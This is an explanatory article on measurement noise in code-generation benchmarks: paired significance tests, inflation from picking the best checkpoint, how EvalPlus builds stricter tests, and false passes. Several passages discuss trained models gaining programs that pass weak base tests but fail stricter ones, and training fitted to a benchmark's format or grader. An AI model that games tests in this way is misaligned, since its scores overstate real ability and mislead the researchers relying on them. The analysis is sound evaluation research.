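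Some changes are large enough to be significant without a list of per-problem results. The syntax reward cut DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 107 to 81 of 164 problems. With those totals, at most 140 problems can have changed outcome, and even then p would be about 0.035, so the decline is significant for every possible pattern of gains and losses.

### How many problems usually change

In *Eval-Arena*, Wang, Gu and colleagues ran the paired test on thousands of pairs of models. For each benchmark, they recorded the smallest gap between two models that was significant and the largest gap that was not. Whether a gap between those two values is significant depends on how many problems the two models disagree on. The table also gives the number of problems in brackets.

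| Benchmark | Smallest significant gap | Largest gap that was not significant | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 4.9 points (8) | 9.8 points (16) | 1.12 |
| HumanEval+ | 6.7 points (11) | 9.8 points (16) | 0.50 |
| MBPP | 3.7 points (14) | 5.8 points (22) | 1.98 |
| MBPP+ | 4.2 points (16) | 5.6 points (21) | 1.66 |

The smallest significant gaps all exceed the minimum of six problems because the weaker model always solved some problems that the stronger one failed. Wang, Gu and colleagues report this in the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms' *Eval Arena* page reproduces, and add that any two models of similar accuracy disagreed on more than about 20 problems.

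By that standard, neither of Qwen2.5-Coder's two changes is significant. With 21 changed problems, the smallest odd number above 20, the p-value is 0.078 for the loss of nine on HumanEval+ and 0.38 for the gain of five on HumanEval.

Wang's later paper, revised in March 2026, turns the pattern into a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as that of a single score. The rule follows if the two models have the same chance of solving any given problem and these chances follow a particular U-shaped distribution, with most problems either easy or hard for both. Half of a single score's variance is then data noise and half is prediction noise. A paired comparison cancels the data noise but counts the prediction noise twice, once for each model, so the total equals the variance of one score. Wang found that the rule closely matched the measured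 noise on several benchmarks.

The rule also gives N × p(1 − p) as an estimate of how many problems change. For Qwen2.5-Coder that is about 17 on HumanEval and 22 on HumanEval+, close to the figure from *Eval-Arena*.

The reward experiment may be an exception. Its models were trained from the same original, so they may disagree on fewer problems than two models from different developers. If static checking changed the results on 15 problems instead of 22, the HumanEval+ loss would be statistically significant.

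### Testing the disagreement itself

HumanEval and MBPP can disagree significantly even when neither the drop on HumanEval nor the rise on MBPP is significant by itself, because the disagreement is measured by the difference between the two changes. The benchmarks contain separate problems, so their sampling errors are independent, and the variance of this difference is the sum of the variances of the two changes.

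Static checking lowered Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score by 3.0 points and raised its MBPP score by 3.7, a difference of 6.8 points between the two changes. Wang's rule of thumb gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the HumanEval change and 2.0 for the MBPP change, so their difference has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.0²), or 3.2. The difference is therefore 2.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.03. On its own, that would be fair evidence that static checking affects the two problem sets differently.

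However, it was one of many comparisons. A result this extreme occurs by chance about once in 30 tries, and the experiment trained 20 models. The same problem affects the individual scores. The 20 models have 80 scores across the four benchmarks, and even if no reward had any effect, a 5% threshold would flag up to four changes on average.

Several weak results can also combine into stronger evidence. Wang suggests dividing each benchmark's change by its standard error to get a z-score, then adding the z-scores and dividing by the square root of the number of benchmarks. For the execution reward, the z-scores of 1.2 on HumanEval and 1.4 on MBPP combine to 1.8, with a p-value of about 0.07. On the plus versions, the combined value is only 0.6. Adding all four z-scores would be a mistake because the formula assumes independent errors, and the HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores come from the same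 programs.

### Why MBPP separates models better

Low noise is useful only if the benchmark's scores also reflect real differences between models. To measure this, Wang, Gu and colleagues compared larger and smaller models from the same series, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided the gap in scores by its noise and scaled the result to a doubling of model size. A ratio of 1 means a model twice as large typically leads by one standard error.

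*Eval-Arena* compares 17 benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is the change in score from doubling a model's size divided by the noise. HumanEval+ has the lowest ratio, at 0.50, and the ratio for MBPP+ is more than three times as high. In the project's notes, MBPP+ appears to rank the larger model first in every series, while HumanEval+ ranks some larger models below smaller ones, for example in Anthropic's Claude 3 series.

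Despite its advantage, MBPP appears to have more faulty problems than HumanEval. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked for problems on which better models tend to do worse, a sign of a faulty test or description. They found this pattern in 4.0% of MBPP's problems and 5.8% of MBPP+'s, compared with 1.2% for HumanEval and 1.8% for HumanEval+. When Wang checked the ten most suspicious MBPP problems by hand, seven were wrong or too vague. No model had solved about 36 of the MBPP+ problems, so those problems do not help distinguish the models.

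Wang, Gu and colleagues attribute MBPP's better ratios to its size. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so a benchmark with 378 problems should have a ratio about 1.5 times that of one with 164. That would raise HumanEval's ratio from 1.12 to 1.70, which explains most of the gap with MBPP's 1.98. But it would raise HumanEval+'s only from 0.50 to 0.76, still less than half of MBPP+'s 1.66. The ratios are medians over a limited number of model series, so some of the remaining difference may be noise.

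In the reward experiment, a flat HumanEval+ score is therefore weak evidence that a training method did nothing. An improvement as large as the gain from doubling the model's size could easily fail to show up in the score.

### What averaging gains

Researchers can't easily add problems to a benchmark, but they can have the model write more programs for each problem. Averaging over K programs per problem divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance unchanged. Wang calculates the effect for two models that score about 50% on HumanEval.

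| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one program per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one program per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes the prediction noise, so each helps much more when combined with the other. The last row assumes enough programs per problem to make prediction noise negligible, but a smaller number achieves much of the gain. If the data noise is 1.5 points, the middle of Wang's range, sampling ten programs per problem reduces the standard error from 4 to 1.9 points and the difference needed from about 8 to 3.7.

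Averaging over repeated samples also avoids the six-problem minimum, which applies when each problem gets a single pass or fail. If a model's chance of success rises from 40% to 60% on each of 20 problems, it gains only four problems on average, but repeated sampling can show that the rise is real.

The benefit is larger on some other benchmarks. The website for Wang's paper, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), lists a paired standard error of 1.9 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software faults. Data noise accounts for only 0.22 points of that error.

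Training can raise a model's average score by making it more consistent, without enabling it to solve any new problems. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem in 60% of its attempts and another that does so in 90%. The second has a much higher pass@1, but if each model takes a majority vote over many attempts, both get everything right. Reinforcement learning may raise scores this way, since it makes programs that already earn a high reward more probable. With enough samples, even a one-point difference becomes statistically significant, so researchers still have to decide how large a gain is worth having.

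### The best of ten checkpoints

Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. They often test several and keep the one with the best score. Lei and colleagues, for example, reported the best checkpoint of each run in their comparison of training data.

Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best score has an even chance of being less than 1.50 standard deviations above the mean, because each score has a 93.3% chance of being below that level and the chance that all ten are is 0.933¹⁰, or 0.5. The average of the best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard deviations, or 2.3 points, above the mean. On HumanEval, selection alone therefore adds nearly four solved problems on average.

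| Checkpoints | Average lead of the best one through chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 3.8 points |

The assumed noise is realistic. Wang's model of problem difficulty puts prediction noise at about 1.8 points for a language model that scores 88% on HumanEval. Data noise matters less here because all ten checkpoints answer the same problems.

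Independence is a less realistic assumption, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so ten of them may behave like four or five independent ones. Real differences in quality also reduce the inflation. If the checkpoints' true abilities also vary by 1.5 points, the best score is on average 3.3 points above the mean, but only half of that gap is luck.

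Picking the best run distorts a comparison most when one side gets more tries than the other. If researchers take the best of ten checkpoints for each of two training methods, the inflation largely cancels, but if they compare the best of ten with an untrained model tested once, all of the inflation counts as improvement. The same applies to choosing between random seeds, prompt layouts or rewards. In the reward experiment, if Qwen2.5-Coder's five rewards were equally good and the noise were again 1.5 points, the best of them on any benchmark would still lead their average by 1.7 points.

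One way to reduce noise is to average results over several checkpoints. On SWE-bench Verified, Wang compared two training runs from the same starting checkpoint. The difference had a z-score of 1.7 at a single checkpoint and 3.5 after he averaged the results for each problem over five consecutive checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of 30 benchmarks and 375 models, also found that averaging over a model's intermediate checkpoints consistently made evaluations more reliable.

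A steady lead over many checkpoints can still be due to chance in which problems the benchmark includes. In an extreme example from Wang, two models each train on a random subset of about half the test questions and can answer only those. If one model's subset happens to be slightly larger, that model will lead at every checkpoint, although neither can answer a new question.

### Why HumanEval+ inherits the luck

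A checkpoint selected for its HumanEval score usually has an inflated score on HumanEval+ as well. Both benchmarks grade the same programs, so a lucky success on HumanEval also counts on HumanEval+ unless the program fails the added tests. Of the 145 programs from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder that passed HumanEval, 138 (95%) also passed HumanEval+. At that rate, a lucky lead of 3.8 problems on HumanEval becomes 3.6 on HumanEval+, or 2.2 points instead of 2.3. At GPT-4's rate of 86%, it would be 2.0 points. The actual lead on HumanEval+ may be somewhat smaller, because lucky successes come from borderline problems, where faulty programs are probably more common.

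Selecting a checkpoint by its HumanEval score does not inflate its expected MBPP score, because the model writes new programs for different problems, and chance gains on HumanEval don't affect those results. Any real improvement in the selected checkpoint should still carry over to MBPP.

Picking the best of ten checkpoints on HumanEval can raise HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores by about two points while leaving MBPP and MBPP+ scores flat. This pattern matches benchmark-specific overfitting, but it can occur without leaked problems or training on HumanEval's format. Stricter tests or a second run with greedy decoding would not reveal that the gain came from luck, but sampling several programs per problem would reveal some of it.

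### Selection and p-hacking

*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) compares choosing models by their HumanEval scores to p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses and reporting one that happens to be significant. For example, if each of ten equally good checkpoints has a 5% chance of appearing significantly different from the original model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming independent tests.

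Matton and colleagues list this selection as one way a benchmark influences a model, along with leaked test problems and synthetic training data. Their evidence is that some models rank noticeably higher on HumanEval or MBPP than on a new set of problems. This pattern is consistent with selection, but leakage would also produce it, so selection's contribution can't be determined from the rankings.

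One defence of the practice is that HumanEval can serve as a development set, a collection of problems that machine learning researchers routinely set aside for comparing versions of a model while they work on it. People's later use of the model would then be the real test. Matton and colleagues accept this defence only to the extent that the development set resembles that use, and they doubt that short, self-contained exercises do.

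Researchers can legitimately use HumanEval to choose a checkpoint if they base the final claim on other data, such as MBPP and MBPP+ scores that played no part in the choice. HumanEval+ doesn't work for this because it uses the same problems as HumanEval, so the luck that helped a checkpoint get selected can also raise its HumanEval+ score. If researchers instead pick the checkpoint with the best average over all four benchmarks, all four become part of the development set, and they need a fifth benchmark to show that the gain is real.

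## How HumanEval+ and MBPP+ detect wrong programs

Some wrong programs pass HumanEval because its tests are too few or too easy. HumanEval+ corrects for this weakness, though not for luck in choosing a checkpoint. *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) covers 557 wrong programs that six models wrote for HumanEval, including 19 that had passed its tests and that researchers identified by hand. One of the 19, by GPT-3.5, gave a wrong answer when the input was zero, a case that HumanEval's tests for that problem leave out.

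Checking programs by hand is slow and probably misses many errors. EvalPlus runs each program on hundreds of generated inputs, and from GPT-4 alone it found 20 incorrect programs that had passed the original tests.

### Generating the tests

According to Liu and colleagues, EvalPlus starts by having ChatGPT write about 30 inputs per problem, called seeds. The prompt contains the reference solution, a few existing test inputs and a request for inputs that are hard to handle. A language model is useful because some problems accept only inputs of a special form. If a function expects a palindrome, almost every random string is useless, but ChatGPT can read the code and write palindromes. Using it to write all the tests would have been too slow and expensive.

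EvalPlus therefore creates most inputs by mutation, or making small changes to existing inputs. It starts with a pool of only the seeds, then repeatedly picks an input from the pool at random and changes it according to its data type. If the result is valid, EvalPlus adds it to the pool, where it can be picked and changed again.

| Type of value | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Number | Add or subtract 1 |
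| True or false | Pick one of the two at random |
| String | Remove, repeat or change a part |
| List, tuple or set | Remove or repeat an item, change an item, or insert a changed copy of one |
| Dictionary | Remove an entry, change its value, or add an entry with a changed key and value |

These rules also apply inside larger structures. To change a list of strings, for example, EvalPlus can pick one string and repeat part of it. It also reuses fragments of earlier inputs, so new inputs are more likely to suit the problem. Liu and colleagues aimed for 1,000 mutated inputs per problem and allowed an hour for each problem. The median problem in HumanEval+ has 982.5 tests, but the average is only 764.1 because some problems have far fewer, including one with 12.

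Some mutated inputs are invalid. For example, if a function accepts only positive numbers, repeatedly subtracting 1 from an input eventually produces zero, for which there may be no correct answer. To discard such inputs, Liu and colleagues added contracts to 83 of the 164 problems. Contracts are lines of code, such as `assert n > 0`, that check whether an input is valid.

EvalPlus then runs the model's program on the remaining inputs and compares its outputs with those of the reference solution, a technique called differential testing. The outputs must match exactly, apart from a small tolerance for decimal numbers. The program must also finish within a time limit. HumanEval's own script allows three seconds in total for all of a problem's tests. In the 2023 experiments, EvalPlus allowed each test 0.2 seconds or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever was longer. A correct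 but slow program can therefore pass HumanEval, fail HumanEval+ and be counted as a false pass.

### Problem 58

In HumanEval's problem 58, a program must return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The EvalPlus team's poster shows a three-line answer from ChatGPT that passed every base test.

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `common_elems = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))` | Finds the shared elements, without duplicates |
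| `common_elems.sort()` | Sorts them |
| `return list(set(common_elems))` | Converts them to a set and back to a list |

The mistake is in the last line. A Python set does not keep its elements in order, so the conversion can undo the sorting. Here are three of the base tests and one of the added ones.

| First list | Second list | Correct output | ChatGPT's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` | `[]` | `[]` | `[]` |
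| `[5, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2]` | `[2, 3]` | `[2, 3]` |
| `[4, 3, 2, 8]` | `[3, 2, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` | `[2, 3, 4]` |
| `[6, 8, 1]` | `[6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The program gets the order right on the three base tests by luck. The standard version of Python stores a small set in eight slots, numbered 0 to 7. A positive whole number goes into the slot that matches its remainder after division by 8, if that slot is free. Python later reads the slots in order. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 go into slots 2, 3 and 4, so they come out sorted, but 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out before 1 and 6. All three base tests have an 8 in the first list but not in the second, so 8 is never a shared element.

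Any two lists that share only 8 and a number from 1 to 7 would expose this mistake, and hundreds of varied inputs are likely to include such a pair.

### The results from 2023

Liu and colleagues graded 26 models on both benchmarks, and almost every score was lower on HumanEval+. The table shows some of their greedy-decoding scores as numbers of problems.

| Model | Passed HumanEval | Passed HumanEval+ | False passes | Share of HumanEval passes that were false |
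|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 | 13% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 14 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 7 | 6% |
| CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 85 | 70 | 15 | 18% |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 8 | 14% |
| StableLM | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The base tests missed a larger share of errors from strong models than from weak ones. They caught only 19 of the 39 GPT-4 programs that failed HumanEval+, but 108 of StarCoder's 116. Weak models often write programs that fail on almost any input, while strong models are more likely to go wrong only in unusual cases.

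The added tests also changed the ranking. On HumanEval, the open models WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama did no better than ChatGPT, but on HumanEval+ both scored higher. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that weak tests can produce wrong rankings. The evidence is thin, because WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by only two problems and Phind-CodeLlama by six, and six is the smallest lead that can be statistically significant in a paired test.

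Neither change of rank appears when the models' programs are sampled at random. Phind-CodeLlama then leads ChatGPT on both benchmarks (71.6% to 69.4% and 67.0% to 62.5%), and WizardCoder-CodeLlama trails ChatGPT on both (61.6% and 54.5%). This comparison slightly favours the open models, because Liu and colleagues reported their best result from four temperature settings but tried only one setting for ChatGPT.

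### Which tests catch the errors

Running hundreds of tests on every program takes time, so Liu and colleagues also made HumanEval+ Mini, a smaller version that averages 16.1 tests per problem. They listed requirements that the full set of tests met, then looked for a small subset that still met all of them, which is a set cover problem. Their greedy method repeatedly adds the test that meets the most requirements not yet met.

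They tried three kinds of requirement:

- **Branch coverage:** the tests must make the reference solution follow every branch that the full set does, such as both outcomes of an `if` statement.
- **Artificial bugs:** the tests must detect every small bug, planted in the reference solution, that the full set detects. Changing `<` to `≤` is a typical example.
- **Other models' errors:** the tests must catch every wrong program by other models that the full set catches. The model under evaluation is left out, so its own errors don't influence the choice.

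The table shows how many false passes each selection caught, calculated from the published scores. All selections include the base tests.

| Tests chosen by | Tests per problem | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Artificial bugs | 11 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Other models' errors | 14 | 16 | 13 | 8 |
| All three | 16 | 17 | 13 | 8 |
| No selection (all tests) | 764 | 20 | 16 | 8 |

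Tests that cover all the code can still miss most false passes. In problem 58, ChatGPT's program has no branches, so a single test runs every line. Tests chosen because they catch other models' errors work much better, which suggests that different models often fail on the same inputs. But a newer model may make mistakes that no earlier model made, and HumanEval+ Mini may lack the tests to catch them.

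More recent models also make errors that tests chosen for coverage miss. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, collected 73,785 faulty programs that five models wrote for four benchmarks, including HumanEval+ and MBPP. They discarded 43,272 because almost any test would reveal the fault, then kept only the hardest fault for each task. Test sets chosen for branch coverage triggered 38.9% of these faults on average, and sets chosen to detect artificial bugs triggered 32.2%. Both figures would be higher if easier faults had been included, but they still show that full coverage is weak evidence of correctness.

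### Defects in HumanEval's reference solutions

EvalPlus treats the reference solution's output as correct, so an error in that solution would produce wrong tests. Liu and colleagues therefore rewrote all of HumanEval's reference solutions and compared the new versions with the originals. They found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

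Problem 124 asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. For months with 30 days, the original solution uses this condition to reject a date:

`month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30`

Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the condition holds if the month has 30 days and the day is below 1, or if the day is above 30 in any month. The function therefore rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December 1999. Putting brackets around the two conditions on the day would fix the error.

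No base test exposes the error in the original solution, so a correct program could still pass HumanEval. But if EvalPlus had taken its expected outputs from that solution, correct programs would have failed any added test with a valid date on the 31st.

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) later ran the 164 original solutions on a newer version of HumanEval+ and found a similar number of failures. Seventeen solutions failed, and the tests could not assess another 4.

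### How EvalPlus built MBPP+

Liu and colleagues' paper covered only HumanEval and named MBPP as a possible next step. According to EvalPlus's release notes, the team later built MBPP+ by dropping 28 badly formed tasks from MBPP's hand-verified set, correcting wrong reference solutions and raising the average number of tests per task from 3.1 to 108.5.

The 21 tasks that the team removed in April 2024 had wrong base tests, according to EvalPlus's documentation. A wrong base test lowers scores on both MBPP and MBPP+, because a program must pass the base tests to count as correct on either. Adding tests can't repair such a task, so the team had to fix or remove it.

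Removing the 21 tasks accounts for most of the four-point rise that the EvalPlus team told users to expect. In the earlier Qwen2.5-Coder example, the removal would add 3.5 points if the model had failed all 21. The team also corrected how it checked some outputs, which may explain the rest.

Some faulty tasks remained. Wang found seven that were wrong or too vague. Of these, *Eval-Arena* lists one with a wrong reference solution, three with examples that contradict their instructions, and three with incomplete descriptions. EvalPlus's changelog records improved reference solutions for three of the seven in June 2024 and credits *Eval-Arena*.

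The number of tasks that no model solved also suggests that MBPP+ has more flaws than HumanEval+. By *Eval-Arena*'s percentages, adding tests raised the number of unsolved tasks from 9 to 36 on MBPP but only from 6 to 7 on HumanEval. So on 27 MBPP tasks, at least one model passed the base tests but none also passed the added ones. Some of these tasks may be hard to get completely right. On others, the added tests may check for something that the description doesn't mention, or the reference solution may be wrong.

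### Counting false passes

The number of false passes follows directly from the two scores. Let B be the number of programs that pass the base tests, P the number that pass both the base and added tests, and F the number of false passes. Every program counted in B either passes the added tests or fails them, so

B = P + F.

Dividing by the number of tasks, N, gives

base score − plus score = F/N.

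Both scores must come from the same programs on the same tasks. EvalPlus ensures this by grading each program once and reporting both results.

The same relation holds for changes during training:

change in B = change in P + change in F.

In the reward experiment, static checking increased the number of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs that passed MBPP by 14. The number that also passed MBPP+ fell by 4, while false passes rose by 18, from 44 to 62, so the whole gain on MBPP came from programs that fail the added tests.

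These are net changes, so static checking may have helped on some tasks, but the total number of programs that pass all the tests did not increase.

The scores that Ouyang and colleagues report for the other rewards give the following counts.

| Reward | False passes on HumanEval | False passes on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7 | 44 |
| Format | 12 | 46 |
| Syntax | 13 | 48 |
| Similarity | 11 | 49 |
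| Static checking | 11 | 62 |
| Execution | 10 | 50 |

False passes increased on both problem sets with every reward, including execution. Most of the increases are small, and all are measured from the untrained model's counts. If that model had unusually few false passes by chance, all five rewards would appear to increase them.

The rise of 18 with static checking is harder to attribute to chance. Whether it is significant in a paired test depends on how many tasks changed between being a false pass and not being one. That number is 106 (44 + 62) minus twice the number of tasks that were false passes both before and after training. The rise is significant at the 5% level if at least 16 tasks were false passes both times. An overlap that large is likely, because tasks with weak base tests are more prone to false passes whichever version of the model writes the program.

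False passes on MBPP also rose when Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder with static checking, by 18 after training on easy problems and by 12 after training on medium ones. Static checking produced smaller increases in the other three models, with 7 more false passes in Seed-Coder, 2 in DiffuCoder and 4 in Dream-Coder.

One possible explanation is that the reward comes from Pylint, which looks for faults such as undefined names and unreachable code. Fixing an undefined name can turn a program that crashes into one that runs, which may be enough to pass three simple tests. But the fix doesn't make the program handle an empty list or a negative number correctly. The scores alone can't confirm this, but comparing the programs from before and after training could.

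### What the added tests cannot detect

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add tests but no new problems, so a gain on either can still be specific to that benchmark's problems. The added tests also can't distinguish a program that a model worked out from one that it memorised, because a correct memorised program passes every test. Memorisation is possible, since *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) found solutions to both benchmarks in public collections of training data.

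A program can also fail the added tests because the description was unclear. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many descriptions don't say which inputs are allowed or how to handle unusual ones. Suppose a problem asks for the largest number in a list and doesn't mention empty lists. One programmer might write a program that returns nothing for an empty list, and another might write one that raises an error. If the reference solution returns nothing and a test includes an empty list, the second program fails, although both readings of the description are reasonable.

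Contracts are meant to exclude such inputs, but the first versions were incomplete. EvalPlus's release notes list corrected contracts for 17 HumanEval+ problems in versions 0.1.6 to 0.2.0, as well as corrections to individual tests and one prompt. Before a contract was corrected, the tests may have penalised programs for their output on inputs it should have excluded.

A program can fail a test without being faulty, and Farrag's audit gives a rough idea of how often this happens. The audit covered original solutions and deliberately faulty programs, and found 34 whose label, "correct" or "faulty", conflicted with strong tests or a specific counterexample. Nearly all 34 were for HumanEval and MBPP tasks. Farrag compared them with the written task descriptions and confirmed defects in 19. In 8 cases the description left the input or the answer open, and in 3 the tests expected the wrong output.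 The other 4 programs had been labelled faulty but met their descriptions. These were not typical model-written programs, so the proportions may not apply to a model's false passes, but they show that some false passes may be reasonable programs.

HumanEval+ and MBPP+ can also accept wrong programs. HumanEval's original solution to problem 141 passes HumanEval+, but Farrag found a defect in it. In another case, the MBPP+ reference solution had the same defect as the original MBPP solution. Comparing a program with a reference solution can't reveal an error they share.

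Other defects in Farrag's audit appeared only on inputs such as very large integers, non-English characters or lists with repeated values. Mutation can miss some of these defects. For example, adding or subtracting 1 rarely turns a small number into one too large for a decimal calculation to represent exactly, so a number that large has to come from a seed.

### Careful code or familiarity?

EvalPlus's documentation recommends comparing a model's base and plus scores. It describes a small drop from base to plus as a sign of rigorous code and a large drop as a sign of fragile code.

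The size of the drop also depends on how many problems the model solves. StableLM has no false passes on HumanEval, but it passes only four problems. GPT-4 has 20 false passes, partly because it passes 145 problems. Dividing false passes by base passes makes the comparison fairer, but it can still favor weak models, since they tend to solve the easiest problems, which have fewer unusual cases to get wrong.

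Phind-CodeLlama passed nearly as many HumanEval problems as ChatGPT and had less than half as many false passes, 7 against 16. It may have written more careful code, or its training data may have contained HumanEval's problems, or very similar ones, with thorough solutions. Its HumanEval and HumanEval+ scores would look the same in either case.

Familiarity doesn't always produce a small gap, either. A model that recited all of HumanEval's original solutions would pass every problem on HumanEval but, by Farrag's count, fail at least 17 on HumanEval+, a gap of at least 10 points, close to GPT-4's 12. If it recited EvalPlus's corrected solutions instead, there would be no gap. Those solutions are now also public, because the downloadable dataset includes them.

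The gap can also differ widely between problem sets for the same model. Before training, 5% of Qwen2.5-Coder's passes on HumanEval were false, compared with 14% on MBPP. If the gap mainly measured how carefully a model writes code, these figures should be closer.

The gap between the two problem sets could arise because the model is more familiar with HumanEval, or because some MBPP+ tasks are nearly impossible to pass. If all 27 tasks that models passed only on the base tests were among Qwen2.5-Coder's 44 false passes, leaving them out would reduce the count to 17 of 285 passes, or 6%. Those tasks would then account for nearly all of the gap, even if the model were equally careful on both problem sets and equally familiar with them.

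## Training that fits a benchmark's wording, format or tests

A model can be better prepared for HumanEval than for MBPP without having seen any HumanEval problems. Its training data may resemble HumanEval's prompts in layout or phrasing, or its training may reward programs for passing tests as weak as HumanEval's. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this benchmaxxing in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. They define it as imitating a benchmark's examples, tuning a model to the benchmark's answer format or guessing what its grader rewards, without training on the test problems.

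### Prompt form

HumanEval and MBPP ask for similar programs in different forms.

| | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the function | In the signature | Only in the tests |
| Number and order of inputs | In the signature | In the tests |
| Form of the result | Usually in the docstring's examples | In the tests |
| What the model has to write | The body of the function | The whole function |

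MBPP's tests therefore serve as instructions as well as grading. In the problem about shared elements, the one-sentence description doesn't mention the name `similar_elements`. A model given only that sentence might write a correct function called `shared_elements` and fail all three tests, because they call `similar_elements`. Adding the tests to the prompt supplies the name, so a different prompt template can raise an MBPP score without changing the model. HumanEval scores don't depend on this choice, because the signature is always in the prompt.

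HumanEval prompts stop partway through a function, which suits a base model because it was trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further on requests and answers, usually replies with a complete function and some explanation. The evaluation script then has to extract the code, and a correct program can fail if the script cuts it in the wrong place.

Training can remove such failures without teaching any programming. Suppose a model writes correct programs for 70% of the problems on both benchmarks, but the script can't run one in ten of them because of how the model presents its answer. The model scores 63% on both. Further training on docstring exercises might fix the presentation on HumanEval alone and raise that score to 70%, a gain of about 11 problems, which is more than most of the changes in the reward experiment. HumanEval+ would rise too,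 while MBPP and MBPP+ would stay flat. Memorising HumanEval's problems would produce the same pattern.

The format reward did not change Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval or MBPP scores, possibly because the model already presented its code properly.

Benchmarks for coding agents, which edit files and run commands in a whole software project, have a version of MBPP's naming problem. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026), a study of 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks, notes that some tasks supply the names and signatures of the functions to write and others leave the agent to work them out. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of missing names in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones. In 25 of them, a test depends on a name or file path that the description doesn't state and an agent can't infer. Units of code with such a dependency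 failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

Removing the affected tests left the agents' ranking largely unchanged, but Ding found that these tests favour agents that reproduce the original project's names. An agent could do that because its training data included the project, which has little to do with how well it programs. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks when the descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none when the benchmark's makers had written or screened the tasks to match the tests.

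### Fine-tuning on a single dataset

Training on one form of problem can also damage performance on others. In *StepCoder*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder model with 6.7 billion parameters on APPS+, their cleaned-up collection of 7,456 programming problems. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the reference solutions, with reinforcement learning based on test results.

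The StepCoder paper tested four kinds of reinforcement learning, all related to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which predates GRPO and uses a critic. The paper's own method, StepCoder, first gives the model most of a reference solution to complete, then gradually leaves more of the program for it to write. The table converts the HumanEval and MBPP percentages to numbers of problems. The MBPP figures fit a set of 500 tasks.

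| Training | APPS+ | HumanEval (of 164) | MBPP (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2% | 128 | 321 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.8% | 91 (−37) | 274 (−47) |
| Plain PPO | 31.7% | 128 (0) | 325 (+4) |
| PPOCoder | 32.1% | 126 (−2) | 319 (−2) |
| RLTF | 32.7% | 126 (−2) | 326 (+5) |
| StepCoder | 36.1% | 129 (+1) | 335 (+14) |

After fine-tuning, the model scored only 0.6 points higher on APPS+ itself and solved over a quarter fewer HumanEval problems than before. Both losses are large enough to be significant in a paired test, regardless of which problems changed outcome. Dou and colleagues found that most of the errors were programs that didn't work, and a minority were wrong function names, which are errors of form. They suggest that fine-tuning on one dataset weakened the model's ability to follow instructions and to generalise.

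Dou and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning can improve performance on unseen tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker. It is safer to say that reinforcement learning did no visible harm. Three of the four methods changed each score by no more than five problems. StepCoder's gain of 14 problems on MBPP would be statistically significant only if no more than 44 problems changed between pass and fail, and Wang's rule of thumb predicts over 100 such changes for two models at this level.

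The comparison doesn't show that imitation itself is harmful, because the two kinds of training also differed in strength. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was 40 times higher in fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning also penalized drifting from the original model. Gentler fine-tuning, or fine-tuning on a mixture of datasets, might have preserved more of the HumanEval and MBPP scores.

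Narrow training has similar limits for agents. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* evaluates models trained on records of agents solving SWE-bench tasks. The models improved little or not at all on LiveCodeBench and on a new set of tasks based on Django, a Python web framework. Training on one type of Django task didn't carry over to the other types either.

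### Rewording HumanEval

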